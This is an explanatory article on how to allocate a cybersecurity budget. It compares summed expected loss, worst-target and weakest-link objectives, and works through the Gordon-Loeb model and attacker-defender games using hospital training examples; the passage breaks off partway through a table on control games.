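# Expected-loss aggregation and weakest-link objectives in security investment

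## What a security budget can be asked to minimise

Security investment is the study of how organisations should spend money on protection against attacks. It combines economics and computer security, and much of it relies on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. In an early model, published in 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found that an organisation should spend a small fraction of the expected loss from a breach on protecting a given set of information. Many organisations, however, cannot choose the size of their budget. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) describes small and medium-sized firms that generally have a fixed budget and little prospect of more, so they can only decide how to divide it.

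To divide a security budget, a defender needs a list of targets and a standard for comparing plans. A target is anything an attacker can choose to attack, such as a database, a machine or a group of employees. Suppose one plan leaves every target moderately safe, while another, at the same price, leaves one target wide open and the rest almost perfectly safe. Prices and probabilities alone don't settle which plan is better, because that also depends on what the defender wants to minimise. It could be the total damage over all targets, the damage at the worst one, the chance that anybody gets in, or the danger to the asset whose loss would hurt most.

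### Risk as an expected loss

Most models of the problem start from a textbook formula for the risk at a single target. Panda, Panaousis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users*, write it as

$$L_i = R_i \times S_i \times A_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the estimated probability that someone attacks target $i$, $S_i$ is the probability that the attack succeeds, and $A_i$ is the value of what the attacker would reach. Their product $L_i$ is the expected loss at the target. Panda and colleagues call $S_i$ the "security level", which is confusing because a high value means an easy target.

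The expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a target is worth 100 and an attack has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, the expected loss is 20, although the actual loss will be either 100 or nothing. The expected loss is an average over many years or many similar organisations, and it gives little idea of how bad one bad year can be.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests a shorter version in its December 2025 guidance on estimating cybersecurity risk. It defines exposure as likelihood times impact, where likelihood combines the chance of an attack with the chance that it succeeds. Practitioners compare each exposure with the risk tolerance managers have set. Managers then aggregate the results across systems, because the total may be too high even when each exposure looks acceptable.

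Safeguards enter the formula through $S_i$. The efficacy of a safeguard, $E_i$, is the share of the target's expected loss that it removes, between 0 and 1. If $x$ stands for a plan, meaning a choice of safeguards, then the remaining loss at target $i$ is

$$L_i(x) = R_i A_i \,(1 - E_i(x))$$

Panda and colleagues assume that efficacy, $E_i$, is always below 1, because attackers may exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about. With no safeguards, $E_i$ is 0 and every attack succeeds under the formula. This assumption is pessimistic but makes a convenient starting point.

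The case study is a hospital with three user groups. A user group is a set of employees with the same access rights. Each group counts as one target because an attacker who deceives any member gets the same access.

| User group | Asset value $A_i$ | Attack probability $R_i$ | Expected loss, unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICT staff | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Clinical staff | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Administrative staff | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
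| Total | 175 | | 65 |

The values could be thousands of dollars. Panda and colleagues chose them and the probabilities as plausible illustrations, not as measurements from a real hospital. An attacker gains most from ICT staff because they run the systems and security, but these staff have little contact with the public. Nurses and doctors meet patients and appear on the hospital's website. Receptionists and medical secretaries handle a large volume of outside email. The three probabilities can add up to 1.5 because they are separate chances, and attackers may target two or three groups in the same period.

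The ICT group has the most valuable assets, but the clinical group has the largest expected loss, although its assets are worth half as much. The administrative group's expected loss is 20, the same as ICT's, even though its assets are worth only a quarter as much. The expected losses depend heavily on the estimates. If the attack probability for ICT staff were 0.3, their expected loss would be 30, the largest of any group.

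The expected total is 65 whether or not the attacks are connected, because the groups' expected losses add up either way. The spread around that total does depend on how the attacks are related. If attacks on the three groups are independent, the hospital has an 8% chance of losing all 175 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) and, by coincidence, the same chance of losing nothing. If attackers tend to hit the groups together, the chance of losing everything could be as high as 20%.

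### Four objectives

In each formula below, $x$ ranges over the plans within the budget. The formulas leave out indirect costs, which are the time, performance or goodwill lost by using a safeguard.

Under the summed-loss objective, also called expected-loss aggregation, the defender picks the plan with the smallest total:

$$\min_x \sum_i R_i A_i\,(1 - E_i(x))$$

The sum for the unprotected hospital is 65. A unit of loss counts the same wherever it falls, so reducing the ICT group's loss by 10 is as good as reducing the administrative group's loss by 10. Much practical planning also uses sums. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every candidate safeguard a cost and a defensive value, then selects the set with the greatest total value within the budget, which is known as a knapsack problem. Adding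 values per safeguard matches adding losses per target only when the safeguards don't overlap, because two safeguards that stop the same phishing email would be counted twice.

The worst-target objective is to make the largest remaining loss as small as possible:

$$\min_x \max_i \; R_i A_i\,(1 - E_i(x))$$

The largest loss among the three groups starts at 25, in the clinical group. Training only ICT or administrative staff does not reduce it. Once the clinical loss falls to 20, all three groups have the same loss, and the maximum then falls only if all three improve. NIST's tolerance check is closely related, since keeping every exposure below a common limit is the same as keeping the largest one below it.

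A weakest-link system is one that fails as a whole as soon as attackers breach any part. The sensible thing to minimise there is the chance of at least one breach. If attacks are independent, that is

$$\min_x \; \Big[\, 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - R_i\,(1 - E_i(x))\big) \Big]$$

The product is the chance that no target is breached. For the unprotected hospital it is 0.08, so the chance of at least one breach is 0.92. The separate asset values no longer matter, because a breach at reception is now as bad as one in the ICT department. If either breach would cost the hospital all 175, the expected loss is 161, compared with 65 when a breach causes losses only in the group where it happens.

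*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) models the same condition as a contest of effort. A defender puts effort $x_i$ into each node of a system and an attacker puts in $y_i$. The defender scores 1 if $x_i \ge y_i$ at every node and 0 otherwise. The outcome can be random because both sides may randomise their effort, so the model needs no attack probabilities.

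The most-valuable-asset rule is to spend first on the asset whose loss would cost most, however likely an attack on it is:

$$\min_x \; R_k A_k\,(1 - E_k(x)), \qquad k = \arg\max_i A_i$$

The expression on the right identifies the target with the largest value, which in the hospital is ICT. Since $R_k$ and $A_k$ are fixed, they don't affect the choice of plan, and the formula amounts to buying the greatest possible efficacy at target $k$. Any remaining money goes to the next most valuable target, and so on.

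### What "weakest link" means in different papers

Economists use the phrase "weakest link" for public goods, which everyone in a group shares regardless of who paid for them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian extended it to computer systems that depend on the efforts of many people. Reliability depends on the sum of the efforts in his "total effort" case and on the smallest effort in his "weakest link" case.

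Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, made security games out of these cases and added one that they named "weakest target". Take three machines with protection levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In the weakest-link game all three effectively have a protection of 0.2, because an intruder who gets in through the poorly protected machine can use it to reach the others. A single weak password at the edge of a company's network is one of their examples. In the basic weakest-target game the attacker compromises the third machine and leaves the other two alone. That suits a spammer who needs some machines, doesn't care which, and takes the easiest. (In these games each machine has its own owner, who decides separately how much to spend. A single defender with one budget has a different problem, although the distinction carries over.)

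Papers on dividing a budget have blurred the distinction between a worst-target objective and a weakest-link model. Fielder and colleagues reason that a defence is only as good as its defence of the weakest target, so they choose the plan with the best result at its weakest target. Their max–min objective is the same as the worst-target formula above when losses are written as negative payoffs. Panda and colleagues, who built on that work, call its approach the "weakest-link" model. But in Fielder and colleagues' budget formula, a breach at one target does not spread to the rest, so a reader who knows the term from Grossklags and colleagues would wrongly expect a model of total collapse.

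Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, use "weakest-link" only in its strict sense, for a defender who must hold every target or lose everything. They contrast this defender with one who collects the value of each target held.

Papers also differ on what makes a target the weakest. Grossklags and colleagues consider only protection level, while Fielder and colleagues use expected damage, which also depends on value and threat. Suppose the hospital gives clinical staff a short course with an efficacy of 0.1 and gives administrative staff nothing. Administrative staff are then less protected, but their remaining loss is 20, compared with 22.5 for clinical staff. An attacker looking for the easiest way in would target administrative staff, while one looking to do the most damage would target clinical staff. The terms are clearest if "weakest-link system" refers to systems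 that fail as a whole and "worst-target objective" refers to the min–max formula over remaining losses.

### A game between defender and attacker

The attack probabilities in the hospital table stay the same whatever the hospital does, just as the chance of hail doesn't depend on who buys a stronger roof. Human attackers, though, may look at the defences before they choose an attack. Game theory is the usual tool for modelling this.

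Suppose the hospital can afford one training course, for either the ICT staff or the clinical staff, and the course removes 80% of the loss at whichever group takes it. The attacker picks one of the two groups, and this choice replaces the attack probabilities. The hospital's loss is the value of the attacked group times the share of loss that remains, which is 20% if that group took the course and 100% if it did not.

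| | Attack on ICT | Attack on clinical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train ICT | 20 | 50 |
| Train clinical | 100 | 10 |

Each row and each column is a pure strategy, meaning a definite choice. The game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the hospital loses. If the hospital trains the ICT staff for certain, the attacker does best by targeting the clinical staff, and the loss is 50. The hospital would then rather train the clinical staff, but the attacker would switch to the ICT staff and the hospital would switch back, so no pair of pure strategies is stable.

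A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities. Suppose the hospital trains the ICT staff with probability $p$ and the clinical group otherwise. The expected loss is $20p + 100(1-p)$ if the attacker targets ICT and $50p + 10(1-p)$ if the attacker targets the clinical group. Both equal 40 at $p = 3/4$. Any other probability raises the expected loss from an attack on one of the groups above 40. At $p = 1/2$, for instance, an attack on ICT has an expected loss of 60. Training ICT with probability $3/4$ is therefore the hospital's minimax plan, the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Always training ICT, the best fixed choice, guarantees only 50. Paarporn and Marden explain that randomising helps because an adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it.

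The attacker's best strategy is also a lottery, in which it attacks ICT one time in three and the clinical staff two times in three. The hospital then loses 40 on average whichever group it trains. The attacker mostly targets the less valuable group because the hospital mostly guards the more valuable one.

This pair of lotteries is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019), in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, restate John Nash's result that every game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. They also point out that the concept has a weakness for security work, because it assumes everyone knows all the possible moves and some of the largest security problems come from moves nobody anticipated.

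Zero-sum games are also attractive for defence planning because the defender's equilibrium strategy is the same as the minimax plan. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with lotteries, the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can guarantee. In the hospital's case both are 40, whereas with definite choices only, the hospital can hold its loss to 50 and the attacker can guarantee only 20. Fielder and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium plan limits expected damage whatever the attacker does, though the hospital may still lose the full 100 in any single attack.

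Fielder and colleagues address the objection that real attackers rarely gain exactly what their victims lose. If a thief sells stolen data for a tenth of its worth to the owner, all the attacker's payoffs shrink in proportion and the equilibrium doesn't change. A thief who particularly wants medical records would change the equilibrium, but the hospital's limit of 40 would still hold because its calculation doesn't use the attacker's motives. Panda and colleagues similarly justify the zero-sum assumption as the worst case for a defender who doesn't know what sort of attacker to expect.

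A hospital board may be reluctant to decide its training by lottery, so both groups of researchers also interpret the probabilities as proportions of staff. Panda and colleagues give the example of training 20% of users once, when they join, and 80% every year. In the two-by-two game, training three quarters of the ICT staff and one quarter of the clinical staff leaves an expected loss of 40 at each group, the same as the lottery, as long as the attacker can't tell who has been trained.

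The defender's expected loss depends on what the attacker can see. In a static game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a sequential game, or Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other responds to what it has seen. If the attacker knows the hospital's odds but not the outcome of the draw, the expected loss is still 40. If the attacker also learns the outcome, the expected loss rises to 62.5 (three quarters of 50 plus a quarter of 100), and the hospital would do better to train the ICT staff outright and accept a loss of 50. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) uses a sequential model in which the defender commits a fixed budget to a set of controls, and the attacker then takes the best remaining path through the network to a single target. The defender's objective is to minimise the attacker's chance of success along that path.

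The hospital's original estimates would have led to a different purchase. With attack probabilities of 0.2 for the ICT group and 0.5 for the clinical group, the course reduces expected loss by 16 for the ICT group (80% of 20) and by 20 for the clinical group (80% of 25), so the planner would train the clinical staff. If the attacker can choose which group to attack, that plan's loss is 100, as its row shows.

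## Adding up the expected losses

The planner who trained the clinical staff was following the summed-loss objective. That was the right purchase if the attack probabilities don't depend on what the hospital does.

### Why minimise a total

If a hospital loses $20,000 when attackers deceive its reception staff and $30,000 when they deceive its ward staff, its total loss is $50,000. An owner who bears the whole loss has little reason to care how it is split.

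An owner who looks only at the largest loss will also reject worthwhile fixes. Suppose a $1,000 fix would remove $10,000 of expected loss at a target that isn't the worst one. The fix has no value under the worst-target objective because it leaves the maximum unchanged, but it is worth $10,000 under the summed-loss objective, so the planner can compare it with other uses of the $1,000.

A planner who adds up expected losses can also ignore how the attacks are connected, because the average number of attacks matters far more. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, using attacks that come in bursts, where each attack makes another more likely for a while. They compared the best spending plan for such bursts with a plan that assumed a steady rate of attack. When the steady rate matched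 the true average, accounting for the bursts improved the expected net benefit by at most 0.6% for a firm that started with no protection. When the steady-rate plan assumed 27 attacks and the true average was about 61, the improvement was between 7.6% and 11.4%. They attribute the small gain in the first case to the objective, which is linear in the losses.

Adding up expected losses suits an owner who is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between two prospects with the same expected value. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) give the example of two investments with even odds, one that earns $200,000 or loses $100,000 and another that earns $40,000 or $60,000. Both are worth $50,000 on average, so a risk-neutral owner doesn't mind which one it gets. Risk neutrality is a fair description of a large company facing modest losses, or of a shareholder with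 stakes in many companies, but a poor one of a clinic that one bad breach would close. Gordon and Loeb therefore leave catastrophic losses out of their model, including those involving national assets, and they note that a risk-averse firm would spend more than the model recommends.

Insurers also charge for how widely losses vary around their average. One standard premium is the expected loss plus a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures that spread. In the simulations by Callegaro and colleagues, the plan that was best for the expected total cut expected losses from about $395,000 to $142,000, and in their mildest case it also cut the standard deviation from about $119,000 to $51,000. So a planner who adds up losses may also reduce the spread, though the objective doesn't include it.

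### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The information's vulnerability, $v$, is the probability that an attack succeeds against the existing defences, and $z$ is the extra money the firm spends on protection. The breach function $S(z, v)$ is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. They assume that $S(0,v) = v$ and that information nobody can breach stays that way. They also assume diminishing returns, so each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it. With enough spending, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero.

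As before, $R$ is the attack probability and $A$ the value at stake, so the expected loss without extra spending is $vRA$. The net benefit of spending $z$ is the loss it removes minus its cost:

$$\big(v - S(z,v)\big)\,RA - z$$

The best amount, $z^*$, satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}(z^*, v)\; RA = 1$$

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar removes only one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar removes less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

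To get numbers, one needs a particular breach function. Gordon and Loeb worked with two families:

$$S_I(z,v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}, \qquad S_{II}(z,v) = v^{\alpha z + 1}$$

The constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 1$ measure how productive security spending is. With $RA$ = $400,000 and a vulnerability of 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000. If $\alpha$ = 0.00001 and $\beta$ = 1, then under the first family the firm should spend $41,421, about a fifth of that loss, which lowers the chance of a successful attack to 0.35.

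In the second family, with the same constants, a firm should spend about $47,000 protecting information with a vulnerability of 0.5 but nothing on information with a vulnerability of 0.8, even though the expected loss there is $320,000. Highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect in this family, and at 0.8 the first dollar spent would save only 71 cents. Gordon and Loeb give the example of news that a company is trying to sell a division. So many people know about it that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved. Gordon and Loeb conclude that managers should often concentrate on information of moderate vulnerability.

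A planner who minimises total expected loss can therefore deliberately leave the largest loss untouched, because the aim is to spend each dollar where it removes the most loss. Someone who defends the worst target first would call this negligence, but Gordon and Loeb would answer that the firm has better uses for the money.

### How much of the expected loss to spend

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending is always below $1/e$ of the expected loss, where $e \approx 2.718$, or roughly 37%:

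$$z^* < \frac{1}{e}\, vRA$$

That is an upper limit, and the best amount is usually well below it. In the first family with $\beta = 1$, the best amount never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, found a condition that guarantees it. The ceiling holds if the breach function is log-convex in spending, which means that the *proportion* of the remaining loss removed by each extra dollar never rises as spending grows. (Baryshnikov proved the same thing independently.) The argument is short. Let $D_0$ be the expected loss before spending and $D^*$ the expected loss left at the best amount $z^*$. At that point one more dollar removes one dollar, which is a proportion $1/D^*$ of what remains. Under log-convexity, every earlier dollar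 removed at least that proportion, so

$$D_0 \;\ge\; D^* e^{\,z^*/D^*}$$

Let $u = z^*/D^*$. Then $z^* = uD^* \le u e^{-u} D_0$. Since $u e^{-u}$ is at most $1/e$, the best spending is at most $D_0/e$.

Lelarge also described a situation that produces such a function. A defender can choose from many protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor below 1. If the protections work independently, their factors multiply, because an attacker has to get past each of them. If the defender always buys the best combination for its money, and can buy fractions of a protection, the breach function is log-convex and the 37% ceiling follows.

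Other functions break the ceiling. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that enough money can remove altogether. If $b$ is the price of complete protection, his function is

$$S(z,v) = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^{k} \quad \text{for } z < b, \qquad S = 0 \text{ for } z \ge b$$

If the expected loss is $100,000 and complete protection also costs $100,000, then with $k$ just above 2 the firm's best choice is to spend almost $50,000, which leaves about a quarter of the loss. Each extra dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining loss than the one before, so Lelarge's condition fails. Gordon and Loeb don't allow a breach probability of exactly zero, but Willemson showed how to replace the end of the curve with a tail that stays above zero, without changing the best spending. His counterexamples therefore come arbitrarily close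 to 50% of the expected loss within the original assumptions. They come arbitrarily close to 100% if the second derivative of the breach function doesn't have to be continuous.

A made-up example helps explain the high figures. A firm has ten branch offices, each with an expected loss of $10,000, and can remove all the risk at any one of them for $9,000. It should secure all ten, which costs 90% of its total expected loss. Securing the first office removes a tenth of that total, and securing the last removes all that remains.

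The 37% figure depends on the shape of the curve, and nobody has shown which shape real defences follow. Willemson saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families matches a real case. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point out that the only ceiling that follows from the general assumptions is that a firm should never spend more than it expects to lose. Fixed costs also raise the percentage, but Gordon and Loeb assume there are none because the firm already has some security in place. They also hold the attack probability constant, whereas Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, found that a defender facing an attacker who responds should generally spend substantially more.

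### Dividing the money between targets

The marginal condition extends easily to several targets. If a firm can spend as much as it likes, it applies the condition to each target separately. If it has a fixed budget, it should divide the money so that the last dollar saves the same amount at every target that gets any:

$$-R_i A_i \, \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial z_i} = \mu \quad \text{for every target } i \text{ that receives money}$$

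A security manager can use $\mu$ to argue to the board for a larger budget. If $\mu$ is 3, the next dollar would reduce expected loss by three dollars. The worst-target objective provides no such measure of the total loss avoided per extra dollar.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies this to an invented manufacturer with twenty sets of information, worth from $20 million to $100 million each. The vulnerabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and they already include the chance of an attack. The firm spends in steps of $1 million and stops when the next step would reduce the expected loss by less than $1 million. The example assumes that spending reduces vulnerability fastest in the most vulnerable sets. Spending $z$ million on a set divides its vulnerability by $(1+z)$ at 0.2, by $(1+z)^2$ at 0.4 and 0.6, and by $(1+z)^3$ at 0.8. The results for the four sets worth $100 million are as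 follows, in millions of dollars.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Saved by 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Best spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 45.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 70.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3 |

The set with the largest expected loss gets $3 million, less than the set with an expected loss of 60 gets. The first million spent on it is the best purchase in the table, but further spending on it stops being worthwhile sooner. The fourth million for the least vulnerable set only breaks even. If the firm had just $3 million for these four sets, it would make the purchases that save 70, 45 and 30 and spend nothing on the least vulnerable set.

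All of this needs estimates, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probabilities. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges this but argues that rough, systematic estimates are still better than an ad hoc choice. Strada and Cimato suggest a more careful method. Like others who sum expected losses, they multiply the frequency of each kind of incident by its cost and by the share of that cost a measure would avoid, then add the results. Where the frequency and the share are both unknown, they ask which combinations would make the measure worth its cost. For instance, a programme costing $200,000 a year breaks even against a $5 million incident with a 10% annual chance if it would avoid 40% of the incident's cost. Managers can discuss whether that combination is plausible without knowing either figure.

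### A game for each safeguard, then a knapsack

Gordon and Loeb treat spending as continuous, but a hospital usually has a fixed budget and chooses from a list of measures, each with a few possible settings. Panda and colleagues built their model for this situation. They add up the expected losses across targets, instead of considering only the worst target, because an attacker may go after every user group for the combined damage. They associate this behaviour with advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled and well-funded attackers who work against chosen organisations over long periods.

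The model has two stages. It begins with a separate zero-sum game for each safeguard. The hospital chooses how intensively to apply the safeguard, which Panda and colleagues call its application level, and the attacker chooses one user group. If the hospital picks level $j$ and the attacker picks group $i$, the hospital's cost is

$$w_L\, R_i A_i \big(1 - E(j,i)\big) + w_C\, C(j,i)$$

Here $E(j,i)$ is the efficacy of level $j$ for group $i$, and $C(j,i)$ is the indirect cost, which is the working time the group spends in training. The weights $w_L$ and $w_C$ let the hospital decide how much each part matters. The solution is the minimax plan, which may be a mixture of levels. Panda and colleagues solve several games for each safeguard, with a different maximum level in each, so that the hospital can choose among plans at different prices. The price of a mixture is the average price of its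 levels, weighted by their probabilities.

The next stage is a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which the hospital either buys a plan or doesn't. It takes exactly one plan for each safeguard, and "do nothing" counts as a plan. Among the combinations that fit the budget, it looks for the smallest total remaining loss:

$$\min \; \sum_i R_i A_i \prod_{\sigma} \big(1 - E_\sigma(i)\big)$$

$E_\sigma(i)$ is the efficacy, for group $i$, of the plan chosen for safeguard $\sigma$.

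The product determines how safeguards combine. If one removes 20% of a group's expected loss and another removes 30%, adding the efficacies would leave 50% of the loss. Multiplying leaves 56% (0.8 × 0.7), because the second safeguard acts only on the loss that remains after the first. Panda and colleagues call multiplying the more conservative choice, which it is compared with addition, but it is right only if the safeguards work independently, as in Lelarge's argument. If they stop the same attacks, because the employees who ignore one course also ignore the other, the pair removes no more than the better one does alone, and 70% of the loss remains. Multiplying also makes the value of a safeguard depend on what else the hospital buys, so the hospital can't rank the safeguards one by one and work down the list.

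### The hospital case study

Panda and colleagues tried the model on the three user groups from the previous section, with two training measures from the CIS controls, a widely used list of security safeguards. One is awareness training that the hospital repeats once a year, twice a year or monthly. The other teaches staff to recognise social engineering (attacks that deceive people), using tests, videos or games for its three levels. The table gives the efficacy for each group, with the indirect cost in brackets.

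| Safeguard and level | ICT | Clinical | Administrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness, once a year | 0.35 (1) | 0.30 (30) | 0.30 (10) |
| Awareness, twice a year | 0.60 (2) | 0.50 (60) | 0.50 (20) |
| Awareness, monthly | 0.80 (12) | 0.70 (360) | 0.70 (120) |
| Recognition, tests | 0.25 (1) | 0.20 (30) | 0.20 (10) |
| Recognition, videos | 0.70 (2) | 0.60 (60) | 0.60 (20) |
| Recognition, games | 0.60 (4) | 0.50 (120) | 0.50 (40) |

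The indirect costs scale with the sizes of the groups, which Panda and colleagues set in the ratio 1:30:10 based on US hospital employment figures. The efficacies are illustrative. Panda and colleagues rank videos highest because an earlier study found that video training best predicted who resists deception, and they assume that ICT staff take up training more readily than others. In this table, games take twice as much time as videos and work less well for every group, so no sensible plan would use them.

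They then simulated 25 runs of 1,000 attacks for each of four games. Each safeguard had one game that stopped at the middle level and another that included the highest. They compared the equilibrium plan with two rules of thumb. Under the cautious rule, a hospital always uses the highest level available. Under the weighted rule, it mixes the levels in proportion to their total payoffs. The weighted rule is odd as printed, because all the payoffs are negative and so the worst level gets the most weight.

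One kind of attacker plays the equilibrium strategy, another picks groups in proportion to the value of their assets, and a third, the opportunistic attacker, picks groups at random. The table gives the average improvement that Panda and colleagues report in the hospital's result when it uses the equilibrium plan.

| Attacker | Gain over the weighted rule | Gain over the cautious rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
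| Equilibrium | 42% | 53% |
| In proportion to asset value | 28% | 34% |
| Opportunistic | 33% | 43% |

The equilibrium plan lost in only one of the four games, by about 2%, against the attacker who follows asset values.

These look like large gains from game theory. The published tables allow a check by hand, at least for the equilibrium attacker and the cautious rule, and the gains turn out to have a simpler source. With equal weights on loss and time, the hospital's costs in the awareness game are these:

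| Level | Attack on ICT | Attack on clinical | Attack on administrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a year | 14 | 47.5 | 24 |
| Twice a year | 10 | 72.5 | 30 |
| Monthly | 16 | 367.5 | 126 |

Whatever the hospital does, an attack on the clinical group costs it most, so the attacker always chooses that group. The hospital therefore does best by training once a year, and neither side has any reason to randomise. In the recognition game, the same reasoning again leads the hospital to choose the lowest level, which is the tests, at a cost of 50.

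| Game | Equilibrium plan | Cautious rule | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness, up to twice a year | 47.5 | 72.5 | 34.5% |
| Awareness, up to monthly | 47.5 | 367.5 | 87.1% |
| Recognition, up to videos | 50 | 70 | 28.6% |
| Recognition, up to games | 50 | 132.5 | 62.3% |

These four gains match those Panda and colleagues report and average 53%. In these comparisons, each side makes the same choice every time, so all 25,000 simulated attacks have the same outcome.

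Almost none of the equilibrium plan's gain comes from stopping attackers. It is the weaker defence, since its yearly training leaves an expected loss of 17.5 in the clinical group and monthly training leaves 7.5. It does better overall because it takes 30 units of the group's time instead of 360. The cautious rule was bound to do badly in a comparison that counts twelve rounds of training a year against it, and in the last game it also has to buy the games that no sensible plan would use.

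Training nobody would be better than the equilibrium plan. With no training, an attack on the clinical group causes a loss of 25, which is less than 47.5 or 50. Panda and colleagues define every game as including level 0, the choice not to apply the safeguard. But the reported gains are consistent only with games that leave out this option, because otherwise the equilibrium would have been to train nobody.

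### From the games to the budget

Panda and colleagues tried budgets of 40 and 100 in the knapsack stage. Both times, the recommendation was the lowest level of each safeguard, which meant awareness training once a year and recognition training with tests. They attributed the lack of variety to the small size of the example. The games provide a more direct explanation. If the equilibrium of every game is the lowest level, as the tables imply, the knapsack has no more intensive plan to choose from, whatever the budget.

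The chosen pair leaves expected losses of 9.75 in ICT, 14 in the clinical group and 11.2 in administration, a total of 34.95 compared with 65 for the unprotected hospital. Awareness training twice a year together with videos would leave only 11.4, but Panda and colleagues give no table of the safeguards' prices, so it is unclear whether that combination fits the budget of 100. If the budget is in thousands of dollars, like the asset values, it is puzzlingly large, because it exceeds the unprotected hospital's total expected loss. Under Lelarge's conditions, a risk-neutral hospital would spend less than 24.

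The printed formula also mistakenly has "max" in front of the sum of remaining losses, although the text describes a knapsack that minimises the combined risk. If the formula were followed literally, the knapsack would always recommend buying nothing, because the total is largest when nobody has any training. The published recommendation shows that the software minimised the sum.

A deeper problem is that the two stages use different objectives. In each game, the attacker strikes one group and the hospital prepares for the choice that would cause the largest loss, which is the worst-target objective. The knapsack then adds up the losses of all three groups, but only for plans selected under the worst-target objective, so every plan that does badly against a single attack on the clinical staff has already been removed. The games also multiply each loss by an attack probability even though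 the attacker chooses the group, which counts that choice twice.

Awareness training once a year reduces the ICT group's expected loss by 7 and takes 1 unit of time. It reduces the clinical group's expected loss by 7.5 and takes 30 units, and reduces administration's by 6 and takes 10. A planner who applied Gordon and Loeb's condition, and counted time and losses in the same unit as the games do, would train only the ICT staff. The model can't produce that plan because each level applies to all three groups, and the attack on the clinical group determines the level.

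The simulations don't test the summed-loss objective either, because they compare ways of choosing a level within a game, before any losses are summed. Panda and colleagues never run the knapsack once with the sum and once with the worst target to compare the hospital's losses. They leave a comparison of several objective functions to future work. Their preference for the sum therefore still rests on an argument about how attackers behave, which the case study doesn't test.

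## Defending the target with the largest remaining loss

A planner who adds up expected losses has to forecast where attackers will strike. Under the worst-target objective, the defender assumes that an attacker can strike anywhere and will choose the place where the defence does worst. Fielder and colleagues take this assumption from the security engineer Ross Anderson, who observed that one flaw the defenders miss can expose a whole network.

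Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, give a small example. An intruder can reach a firm's database by several routes, and the firm can afford two of four equally priced safeguards. The safeguards cut the intruder's chance of success at the steps they protect to 40%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The firm should buy the first and the third, which limit the intruder's chance of success on the best route to 40%. The fourth is the strongest, but buying it uses half the budget and leaves one route completely open.

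### A ceiling on the loss

The minimax plan minimizes the largest remaining loss at any target. In the hospital's training game, that loss was 40 under the minimax plan, compared with 100 under the plan based on estimated attack probabilities.

This approach suits a small firm, which rarely has statistics on who attacks it. But the ceiling on expected loss applies to each attack separately, so attackers who hit three targets can cause up to three times that loss.

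### Control games

Fielder and colleagues define a target as a vulnerability paired with a depth in the firm's network, where depth represents how confidential the data are. The same flaw on a public web server and on a server in the private part of the network therefore counts as two targets. The impact of a breach, $A_t$, depends on the depth, and the threat value, $R_t$, depends on the vulnerability.

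For each safeguard they set up a control game, of the kind that Panda and colleagues later used for the hospital. If the firm applies the safeguard at level $l$ and the attacker picks target $t$, the firm's cost is

$$R_t A_t\,(1 - E(l,t)) + C(l)$$

where $C(l)$ is the indirect cost of the level. (Fielder and colleagues print the damage minus the indirect cost and call it the defender's payoff. Taken literally, this would reward the firm for being robbed, but their argument makes sense if both terms are costs.)

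A hypothetical firm can scan its systems for flaws monthly or continuously. Continuous scanning slows everyone down, which costs the firm 8. One target is outdated software on an internal database, where the expected loss is 50 with monthly scans and 10 with continuous ones. The other is a flaw in the public website that the scanner can't recognise, so the expected loss is 20 either way.

| | Attack on database | Attack on website |
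| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly scans | 50 | 20 |
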